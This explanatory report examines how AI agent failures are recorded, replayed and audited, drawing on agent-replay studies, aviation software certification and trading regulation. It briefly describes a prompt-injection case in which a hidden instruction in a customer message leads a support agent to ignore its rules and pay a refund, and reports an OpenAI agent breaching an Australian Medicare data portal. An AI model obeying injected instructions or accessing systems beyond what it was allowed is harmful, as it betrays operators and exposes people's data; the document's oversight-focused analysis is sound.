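Recordings have a clear practical use in debugging. agrepl's developers suggest attaching the recorded file to a bug report so that a colleague can step through the same failure. In their talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul recommend recording the inputs and outputs at each boundary because failures in live service often disappear when someone reruns the prompt. They replay a mistaken stock order from its record and turn the recording into a test that needs no further model calls.

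### Running the tools again

Sometimes an investigator keeps the model's recorded output but runs the tools again, for example to see what the agent's commands did to a database. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this works in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 runs by an agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They made no new model calls, so the model could not cause any differences.

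The apps also use random numbers, which Liu and Lu controlled in two ways. One method set the seed once, at the start of the run. The other reset the generator to the same seed before each of the agent's interactions with the apps. They tried each run twice under each method, for a total of 284 attempts. A run counted as reproduced only if both attempts matched the original's printed output, database changes, and results on AppWorld's own tests.

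| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 runs | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the generator let 26 more runs pass the strictest check, but only four more when Liu and Lu ignored the printed text. Most of the rejected runs had failed over a trivial difference in the printed expiry time of a login token, which the apps choose partly at random. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both methods. Of the 30 runs with more than one, one passed when the seed was set once and 27 passed with resets. One run was too slow to finish under either method.

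The four remaining runs had real differences in their stored data, including password-reset codes. Whether these matter depends on what the investigator does next. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run passed every check, but their random-number generators had stopped at different points. Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to both and got the same reply, but the stored data then differed. When they aligned the generators first, the difference disappeared. In another test on that run, an attempt to change a playlist succeeded in one reconstruction and failed in the other because a logout had cancelled different login tokens.

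Investigators can therefore establish what happened in a run and still be unable to continue it reliably from that point. The audit covers only one model's failures in an old version of one simulated environment, so other systems may have quite different rates. But a repeatable model would not have helped with any of the 26 runs, because the randomness was in the apps.

### Would it happen again?

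The record of one refusal does not show whether the agent refuses such requests half the time or once in a million. Only rerunning the agent can show that. If the agent is deterministic and the seed counts as an input, a single rerun shows how it always responds to that exact request and seed. The airline usually cares more about the next customer, whose wording and seed will differ, so it needs to know the refusal rate. If an agent refused none of 300 independent reruns, the airline could be about 95% confident that the refusal rate was below 1%.

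The rate also depends on what the investigator counts as the same behaviour. In July 2026, Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance alerts and data errors. For each case, he measured the share of runs that gave the most common decision and the share that followed the most common path.

| Average agreement across three runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
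|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures cover 570 of the 600 runs, since he excluded cases with an invalid record. Even where all three decisions agreed, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and referred the problem to a human every time. But it worded one search differently in the first run and found no earlier cases, while the other two runs found a record of 50. An auditor who compared only decisions and tool names would have missed this difference. The difference didn't change the outcome, and some of the other variation was only in how the agent phrased its reasons.

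In a separate test, Khatchadourian ran two small models locally on 50 cases each, eight times per case. Every case required the same four tools. Apart from one case with formatting failures, the decisions, text and paths never varied between runs. So an agent can be very repeatable when its task leaves it little to decide, though this is weak evidence about agents that choose their own steps.

#### A withdrawn finding about accuracy

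Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, the source of the earlier figures of 84% agreement on decisions and 26% on tool order, has changed a great deal between versions. The second version reported 4,705 runs. Across 21 combinations of model and task, it found a correlation of −0.11 between how consistently an agent decided and how often it matched the expected answer. This weak correlation does not by itself show that determinism and accuracy are unrelated.

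The study no longer supports that conclusion. In a correction dated September 20, 2026, Khatchadourian kept the correlation of −0.11 as a historical description but stated that it was not evidence of independence. One of the three tasks, about investment portfolios, had inconsistent totals and labels. The fourth version, from October 2026, drops that task and the correlation, leaving 2,957 runs. Even with sound data, 21 points could not have settled whether more consistent agents tend to be more accurate, since the usual 95% interval around −0.11 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.3.

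### What caused the refusal?

A log shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent retrieves the order, decides on a refund, sends the money and confirms this to the customer. The payment step is a poor place to look for the cause, because the agent had already made the decision. Asking another language model to find the faulty step in the log does not work well either. Shah notes that the best such method found the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

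Shah's method changes one step and observes what follows. It keeps all the steps before step k as they were, asks the model to choose step k again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times to estimate

P(bad outcome | step k redrawn).

If the probability falls well below 1, choosing again at step k would often have prevented the bad outcome.

Suppose the airline's agent looked up the order, looked up the fare rules, decided to refuse and recorded the refusal. Suppose it refuses 40% of the time at the decision step, whatever it did before. Rerunning the agent 100 times from the decision step would give about 40 refusals, with a 95% interval of 31% to 50% for the refusal rate. Rerunning it from the order lookup would also give about 40 refusals, because the agent would make the decision again each time, so the lookup would seem just as important as the decision.

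Shah avoids this by choosing the latest step where redrawing still makes a clear difference. The final step only records the refusal, so redrawing it would change nothing, and the method would correctly select the decision instead.

#### When two steps share the blame

That rule picks out one step, but a failure can require two. In one of Shah's test cases, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step while keeping the other's mistake prevents the failure 70% of the time. Adding the two effects gives 140%, which double-counts the blame.

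Shah divides the rise in the chance of failure between the steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all orders in which the steps can be added. With both steps redrawn, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one step at its mistake raises the chance to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21, and holding the second as well raises it to 1, a contribution of 0.70. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

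Shah checked the method only on small artificial systems with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. The method also needs simulated tools, since rerunning a real refund agent 100 times could pay out dozens of refunds. Stored tool results are not enough because they stop being valid once the agent takes an unrecorded path, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* points out. That work recommends a simulator, followed by a small live trial in case the simulator and the test miss the same problem.

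The method works because the agent samples its actions. If the agent were fully deterministic, redrawing a step would return the same action, and the investigator would have to force a different action or edit a tool result instead, which Shah's program also allows. Fixed seeds could still help, since Shah notes that isolating the effect of a single step would require using the same random numbers in the runs being compared, and leaves this for later work. These experiments locate the step at which the outcome was still open, but they don't explain why the model preferred one action to another.

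### Qantas Flight 72

In one well-documented aviation case, investigators could reproduce only part of what went wrong. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, almost three minutes later.

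The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years. According to its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply flight data had begun to send brief false readings marked as valid. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control computers normally averaged the angles from two of the units. If one suddenly differed from the rest, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false reading arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it. On Flight 72, they averaged a false reading of 50.6° with a correct one of 2.3°, got about 26°, and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling.

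Airbus engineers reproduced this in a simulator. They first showed that the recorded movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the aircraft, fully explained its motion, which ruled out turbulence. The pilots' recorded inputs did not explain the elevator movements. The engineers then varied the timing of the false readings and found that one lasting 0.4 seconds beyond the waiting period produced the first pitch-down. The second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four false readings. This kind of test works because the control program always responds the same way to the same readings.

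Nobody could reproduce the fault in the data unit. The unit passed extensive tests, and the fault had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation across all units of that model. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but could not determine what triggered the error. It considered a software bug, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely. It had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip.

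The investigators still identified causes that people could act on. The control program had a gap that Airbus's safety assessment had missed, and the data unit's self-tests did not catch the false readings. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off a faulty unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew followed the latest procedure and stopped the false air data. Airbus also redesigned the control program, and by November 2009 Qantas's A330s had an interim version.

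Because nobody could reproduce the fault, the data unit's manufacturer did not know how it arose and had little scope to prevent it. The manufacturer instead improved the unit's ability to detect the fault. An airline with a refund agent might be in a similar position. It may never learn why the model wrote one strange sentence, but it can find out why the scaffold turned that sentence into a refusal, and change the scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because the part nobody could reproduce on Flight 72 was a rare sensor fault, whereas in an agent it is often the part that makes the decisions.

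### What can spoil a record

All of this depends on the record containing what the investigator needs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking in advance whether each recorded decision can be replayed, rating the replay as possible, degraded or impossible, and listing the missing evidence. If the airline had stored the customer's message and the final letter but not the fare rules the agent retrieved, a check like this could reveal the gap before anyone complained.

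Missing entries in an agent's logs are hard to notice when every log lacks the same ones. In September 2026, Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 agent runs and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. The logs of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each lacked the same calls. A format check accepted every log. A check for required tools caught the 24 runs in which the task needed tools, but missed the other 24. Only a comparison with a second record, made by the component that ran the tools, caught all 48. An operator who wants to rely on its logs should therefore have the agent's tools keep their own logs.

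#### Tampering and invention

The airline controls the log and may have reasons to alter it. A common protection is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one and give the latest hash to an outsider. If anyone later changes an old entry, the hashes will no longer match. *NovaFabric* likewise reconstructs runs from sealed records designed to reveal tampering. But a seal shows only that the record hasn't changed since it was sealed, and the operator could have sealed a false one.

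Determinism makes an agent's record easier to verify. The web article *reproducible agent trajectory* argues that if other people can rerun an agent and get the same actions, they can detect an invented record. It compares this to a practice in software security, where outsiders rebuild a program from its published source and check that the result matches the version people download. With repeatable inference, an auditor who had the model's weights, the recorded prompts and the seeds could confirm that the model produced each recorded output.

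That check would not verify what the tools returned. A dishonest operator could invent a database reply, give it to the real model and record the model's real response. An auditor could catch this only with a record from whoever runs the database. Most airlines also rent their models, so they could not give the auditor the weights.

#### Privacy

A log complete enough for replay holds the customer's messages and bookings, and perhaps the illness that made her cancel. European data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. An operator could store only a hash of each tool result, so that an auditor could check whether two runs retrieved the same data without seeing the data. But a replay needs the data itself, which a hash doesn't contain. Anyone with the hash could also work out a short result, such as yes or no, by hashing the possible answers.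 The operator could instead encrypt the full log, let only a few people open it, and delete it after a fixed period. This would preserve more evidence but put the customer at greater risk.

#### Retired models

Once a provider has retired the model, re-execution and Shah's experiments are no longer possible, but replay from the record still works because it never calls the model. Substituting a newer model would show how the airline's current agent handles the request, which may be useful, but not how likely the old one was to refuse it.

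Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps later tests possible in principle, but it does not give customers or tribunals access to a retired model. An airline that expects disputes would need a contract that guarantees access, or it could run its tests before the model is retired and keep the results.

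### The duty to keep logs in the EU

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the systems in use. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

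The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

Article 12 requires a record of events, but it does not require the system to repeat its outputs. It specifies what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a company might log every decision without storing the prompts and tool results needed for a replay. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for some disputes. If a customer complains after a year, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

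### The Medicare portal breach

A log is also of little use to people who don't know anything has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

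For those three months, late disclosure was the Australian government's obstacle. It could not request the agent's logs or question OpenAI about a breach it had not heard of, and a deterministic agent would not have changed that. Repeatability could matter to OpenAI's engineers, who would want to know how often an agent given the same task would do this again. But the government first needed prompt notice and a trustworthy record.

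## How aircraft software is certified, and the part determinism plays

Aircraft software only partly supports the case for deterministic AI agents, though advocates often cite it. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, does not list determinism as an objective, although its tests would mean little if the same inputs could produce different results. Machine learning fits the standard badly because nobody can trace a trained network back to a list of requirements, which is a separate problem from determinism. Regulators therefore have to rely more on statistical testing, which establishes an upper limit on an agent's failure rate equally well whether or not the agent is deterministic. Determinism makes it much easier to show that a particular fault is gone, but this helps less when an agent almost never gets exactly the same request twice.

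### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software, published in December 2011 by RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators accept it as a way for a company to show that its software is fit to fly. The standard has five levels, and higher levels require more checks. Each level reflects the most severe failure the software could contribute to, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2003), explained in an order about the previous edition, DO-178B.

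| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour on a large airliner | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | None | No set amount |

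The limits in the third column come from the rules for whole aircraft systems and cover failures from any cause. DO-178C sets out what a company must do to find mistakes before the software flies, but it doesn't give a permitted failure rate for software.

Most of that work concerns requirements. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it is flying low with its wheels up. Engineers turn this into a software requirement, such as "sound the horn when the gear is up and the height is below 500 feet", break it into more detailed requirements, and then write the code. At the higher levels, a reviewer must be able to trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests. If a line serves no requirement, the company has to remove or justify it.

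The tests also come from the requirements, and the last column of the table is a check on whether there are enough tests. The horn's code contains one decision with two conditions, gear up and height below 500 feet. A single test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the horn stays silent. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the gear up, and only the height below 500 feet. If the tests leave part of the code unused, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

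Level D, which covers software whose failure would be minor, is much looser. The FAA explained that Level D's 28 objectives under DO-178B serve mainly to investigate what the software does and to control which version is in use. The finished program must meet its general requirements, but nobody has to verify the source code or trace it to detailed requirements. A company can therefore use commercial software written to other standards, and aviation already accepts such software as a black box.

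Flight software also has to finish on time, since a correct command to the elevators is little use if it arrives a second late. Under DO-178C, reviewers check the longest time the code could take to run. The FAA's *AR-06/35*, a report on software development tools, lists "deterministic timing guarantees" among the things safety-critical aviation systems must provide.

### Does the standard demand determinism?

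DO-178C assumes determinism more than it requires it. Engineers write down each test's inputs and expected result before running it. If the same gear position and height could either sound the landing-gear warning horn or leave it silent, one successful test would show only that the horn sounded that time. Measurements of how much code the tests exercised would also vary between runs.

Still, a company could write a requirement that allows random behavior. For example, a radio might wait a random time before it repeats a message, so that two radios don't keep interrupting each other. The requirement can specify a wait of 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the tests can check that every wait falls in that range. Engineers can trace such a program to its requirements as easily as any other.

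DO-178B, which is still in use, explicitly requires determinism in one place, its rules on tools. The FAA's order *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) covers both editions. A tool here is a program that helps build or check the aircraft's software, such as one that generates tests. A company that relies on a tool's output without checking it in some other way must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable. One of the order's criteria is that "only deterministic tools may be qualified".

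Under the order, a tool whose output varies can still count as deterministic if every possible variation is provably correct, unless the tool affects the program that goes on the aircraft. If another activity confirms the tool's output, the tool needs no qualification. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, takes a similar position on AI tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Under these rules, an engineer could use a language model that gives a different answer each time, if something else checks every answer. This is close to the view that an agent's behavior may vary within fixed checks.

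Regulators have also had to decide what determinism means for multi-core processors, whose cores run programs side by side. The cores share parts such as memory, so a program on one core can delay a program on another. The delay depends on what the other program is doing, much as a model's rounding depends on other customers' requests. The FAA's *AC 20-193* (January 2024) defines determinism as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome" within a set time and with some repeatability. The prediction usually rests on what the system has already done and the data it has received. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) uses the same definition. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, the regulators took it from another standard because multi-core systems could not meet the definition in DO-178C.

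This definition includes time, which Qin and colleagues' definition of a deterministic model server does not. A server that returned exactly the same text on every run, but took two seconds on a quiet night and 20 on a busy afternoon, would be deterministic by their definition but not by the FAA's. The delay hardly matters for a refund, but it might matter more than the wording for an agent that has to stop a payment before it clears.

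### Where machine learning breaks the scheme

Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The aircraft still has requirements, and the network has one too, perhaps to find the runway from three miles away in daylight. But engineers can't break that requirement down any further. They can't work out what the 40,000th weight should be from a rule about edges or painted lines, because training set it.

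The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, describes the links between requirements as "broken" at this point. The trained network takes the place of the detailed requirements. The designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network directly, and so cannot check that they cover the general ones. The FAA adds that engineers would struggle to list the ways a network might fail, because some of its odd behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the same gap. Humans write the design of ordinary software for other humans to read, and they can trace each piece of code to something the aircraft needs. A machine produces the detailed design of a trained model, which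 nobody can trace directly to those needs.

The tests of code structure also lose their value. A network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so almost any image makes it run nearly all of its statements. A manufacturer could meet Level C's requirement with a single photograph and still know almost nothing about whether the network finds runways.

None of this involves chance. Once training ends and the engineers freeze the weights, the network is a fixed calculation. If the aircraft's computer adds the numbers in the same order each time, the same image will always give the same answer. Traceability and determinism can each occur without the other:

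| | Same inputs, same result | Result may vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers can trace the code to requirements** | Gear warning | Radio with a random wait |
| **Engineers cannot trace it** | Frozen runway network | Agent that samples, with the seed not counted as an input |

Making the refund agent deterministic would move it one cell to the left. The airline could then reproduce a refusal, but it still couldn't point to the part of the model that applies the fare rules. A fixed seed or a batch-invariant server would not let it account for the model the way aviation accounts for every line of code.

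### "Deterministic" and "non-deterministic" descriptions of AI

Official descriptions of machine learning in aviation seem to conflict. The FAA describes AI that has finished learning as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a presentation to an advisory committee by the agency's chief scientist for AI, likewise states that "learned AI creates deterministic algorithms". But EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the joint committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software.

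The FAA is describing the finished program, which does the same thing each time it gets the same input. EUROCAE doesn't explain its phrase, but the phrase fits how engineers produce and judge such a program. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA mentions this "stochastic origin" as one reason people find the behaviour of these systems hard to understand. Engineers also judge a network by statistics, such as the share of test images in which it finds the runway. This can make a deterministic network seem random, because nobody can tell beforehand which images it will miss.

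The two sides don't really disagree. The FAA refers to "the stochastic nature of AI" when it calls for new testing methods. The slides by SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and treat only the hardware as failing at random.

A language-model agent that samples its outputs fits neither description well. Its weights are frozen, so it has finished learning in the FAA's sense, but it can still refuse a customer on one run and approve her on the next. Unless the random seed counts as an input, the agent resembles hardware that usually works but sometimes fails, and it makes little sense to call it simply correct or incorrect.

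#### Learned and learning systems

The FAA cares more about whether a system can change while in use. The agency calls a system "learned" if it stays the same during use. The designer trains it, tests it over the range of conditions it will meet, and submits that version for approval. The designer may later use data recorded from aircraft in service to train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance.

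A learning system changes while it operates, so nobody can approve each version in advance, and any assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that these systems might need new regulations, such as periodic recertification. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that continuous learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers must train offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process.

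Determinism and freezing are different properties. A learning system that changed its weights by a fixed rule would be deterministic, because the same starting state and the same history would always lead to the same behaviour. But its weights would keep changing, so nobody could tell from last month's tests how it behaves today.

Many agents don't fit neatly into these categories. Suppose the refund agent saves notes about past cases and reads them before each decision. Its weights never change, so it would count as learned, but after a thousand cases the notes could make it behave quite differently. If an airline rents its model and the provider replaces it, the airline has a new version whether or not anyone tests it. To follow the FAA's approach, an operator would have to treat any change to the model, the instructions or the stored notes as an update that needs testing. This would probably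 make the airline more accountable than setting the temperature to zero would.

The FAA also states that AI "is not accountable for anything", even though it may control some functions of a flight. The designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else. The agency avoids describing AI in human terms because doing so can blur this responsibility.

### The rules under way in Europe and the United States

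As of December 2026, aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they require a system to do its job and keep the effects of failures acceptable without specifying how, but it considers the detailed software guidance inadequate. For now, it deals with companies project by project and wants them to gain experience where a failure would do little harm.

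EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. According to EASA, the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It applies to networks trained on data, and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act alongside people under their oversight (Level 2). EASA will add other techniques later, including generative AI (the category that includes language models), according to the agency's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

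The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on September 10 that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had not yet answered them or issued the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

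The joint committee's standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first issue covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, and only up to Level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE explain this cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee has missed several target dates for publication. EUROCAE once gave December 31, 2025. The slides gave June 2026, and the committee then still had about 1,800 comments from one ballot to address. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

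Aviation certification doesn't cover the refund agent, since a refused refund doesn't endanger a flight. It is also an incomplete model for certifying agents, because aviation regulators have not yet covered language models. They have started with frozen systems whose failures would do limited harm, and they ask for evidence about data and performance as well as repeatable behaviour.

### How much a clean test record can prove

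If nobody can trace an agent's decisions to requirements, an operator has to learn about it mainly by testing. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent fails on a request x, where the seed does not count as part of x. For a deterministic agent, q(x) is always 0 or 1. For a sampling agent it can be anything in between. Requests arrive with some natural frequency, and the agent's overall failure rate is the average of q(x) over them:

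p = E[q(x)].

Now suppose the airline draws n requests at random from the same mix that its customers send, runs the agent once on each with fresh random numbers, and sees no failures. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

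The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For n = 300 the bound is 1%, as in the earlier example of 300 reruns without a refusal. One failure in the n trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

The calculation uses only the average p, so it doesn't matter how q(x) varies between requests. Suppose a deterministic agent wrongly refuses every customer with an apostrophe in their name, who make up 1% of customers, and no one else. A second, nondeterministic agent wrongly refuses each customer with probability 1%. Each agent would pass 300 randomly chosen requests without a failure about 4.9% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An airline estimating how many customers its agent will wrongly refuse next month therefore gains no statistical advantage from making the agent deterministic.

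The trials have to be independent. Running a deterministic agent 300 times on one request gives no more information than running it once. Repeats are also a poor use of money when the aim is to measure an average. Suppose a deterministic agent fails on 10% of requests, and the airline can afford 1,000 runs. Testing 1,000 different requests gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 requests repeated ten times each.

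#### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula shows why aviation doesn't rely on tests of this kind for its most critical software. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running day and night. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. They concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates, and that using several independently written programs would not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the programs fail independently. DO-178C emphasizes requirements and reviews in response to the same difficulty. Following this process doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours either, but it gives engineers another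 reason to trust the software.

At Level C, where the joint committee has set its cap, the limit is about one failure in 100,000 hours. Testing software against that limit would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could complete in about four months. A refund agent's target could be even less strict. If the airline would accept one wrong decision in 10,000, it needs 30,000 test requests without a mistake, and it can run many of them at once.

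The main obstacle is probably getting the right test data rather than the cost of computing. Somebody has to know the right decision for each of the 30,000 requests, and the requests must resemble the ones customers will actually send. The bound is therefore weakest when people are trying to make the agent fail. If customers learn that a certain phrase gets refunds approved, for example, the mix of requests changes and the old bound no longer applies.

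### What determinism adds to testing

Once a failure turns up, the first agent in the apostrophe example is easier to diagnose than the second. Engineers can repeat its mistake, change the customer's name, and find that the apostrophe caused it. The second agent's mistake disappears when they run the request again, and nothing in the request explains it.

A deterministic agent also lets engineers confirm a repair by rerunning the failed request once. Suppose instead that a sampling agent fails on a request 5% of the time, and a change to its instructions has no effect on the fault. If the engineers repeat the request 20 times, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every run will succeed and they will wrongly believe they have fixed it. They would need 59 successful runs in a row to cut this chance to 5%, or about 300 if the original failure rate was 1%.

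With deterministic software, passed tests also stay passed as long as nothing changes. Software companies commonly rerun all their tests after each change, and if a test that used to pass now fails, the change must have caused it. A sampling agent, however, can fail a test by chance. If each of 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of failing on any run, at least one will fail in 63% of complete runs even if the agent hasn't changed. Engineers who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring real failures too.

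An agent that samples its outputs gets some of these benefits if its seed is fixed. If the seed counts as an input and the server is batch-invariant, engineers can repeat a failure exactly. But success with one seed doesn't guarantee success with another. If the live agent uses a new seed for each customer, testing every request with the same seed explores only one of the many ways each decision could go. Engineers also need many seeds to confirm a repair, because any change to the instructions shifts the probabilities, and the old seed may then lead to a good answer by luck while the fault remains.

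### Requests that never come back

All these guarantees apply only to the exact inputs that the engineers tested, and an agent hardly ever receives the same input twice. A refund request contains a name, an order number, a date and a message in the customer's own words. The agent's later steps also depend on what its tools return that day. Even if the airline tested a deterministic agent on a million old requests, almost all of next week's requests would be new.

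Engineers can test ordinary flight software without trying every input. The gear warning treats every height below 500 feet alike, so a few tests near the boundary, say at 499, 500 and 501 feet, can stand for thousands of possible heights. Engineers can justify this by reading the code. Reading it also lets them confirm that a repair covers a whole class of inputs, as Airbus could when it redesigned the control program after Qantas Flight 72. Nobody can read a language model this way, and Rabanser and colleagues found that harmless rewording changes some models' behaviour, so similar requests may not get similar treatment. Even if the deterministic refund agent now handles Ms O'Brien's request correctly, the airline still has to test Mr O'Connor's. Much of the assurance that people associate with determinism in aircraft software comes from engineers being able to read the code.

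The runway network has the same problem, since a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. EASA, the European regulator, deals with this by limiting and sampling the inputs. It expects a developer to declare the conditions in which a system will operate and to test whether it copes with new examples and disturbances within them. The operator must then monitor it for declining performance. An airline could do the same for refunds without needing a deterministic agent. It could declare that the agent handles three languages and certain types of fare, test it on a fresh random sample from that range, and pass everything else to staff.

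An operator can also make inputs recur by reducing them to a few facts. Suppose the model reads the customer's message only to fill in a form with the type of fare, the number of days before departure and the reason for cancelling. With six types of fare, 30 ranges of days and ten reasons, only 1,800 forms are possible. The airline can test the decision step on all 1,800, and if that step is deterministic, every later customer with the same form will get the same result. The airline could probably also write such a step as ordinary code and trace it to the fare rules. The step that fills in the form would still receive a new message each time, and the airline could only estimate how often that step makes mistakes.

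## What regulators require of trading algorithms

The main EU and US rules on trading algorithms require firms to test their software, record their orders and block orders that exceed preset limits. They do not require an algorithm to produce the same order whenever it receives the same inputs. India's regulator treats algorithms differently depending on whether users can replicate their logic, but that distinction is more about disclosure than determinism.

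Trading is in some ways a closer comparison for AI agents than flying. Programs already buy and sell with little human involvement, faster than anyone can check, and against opponents who profit from their mistakes.

### Testing, limits and a way to stop

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the EU's detailed duties. A firm must test an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it, mostly in an environment separate from its live systems. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for these duties.

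The tests must ensure, among other things, that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring determinism, but an algorithm that makes random choices can still meet it. Suppose a firm wants to buy 100,000 shares without other traders noticing. Its algorithm splits the purchase into orders of 300 to 700 shares and picks each size at random. Two runs on identical market data would produce different orders, as the firm intended. The firm can still test that every order falls within the range and that the total never exceeds 100,000.

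Once an algorithm is live, the regulation relies heavily on limits on the orders themselves. The firm's systems must block orders priced outside a set range, orders of unusual value or size, and excessive messages to an exchange. If a share trades at €10 and the firm allows prices within 5% of that, its systems block a bid of €15, whether the algorithm calculated the price or drew it at random. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must also switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

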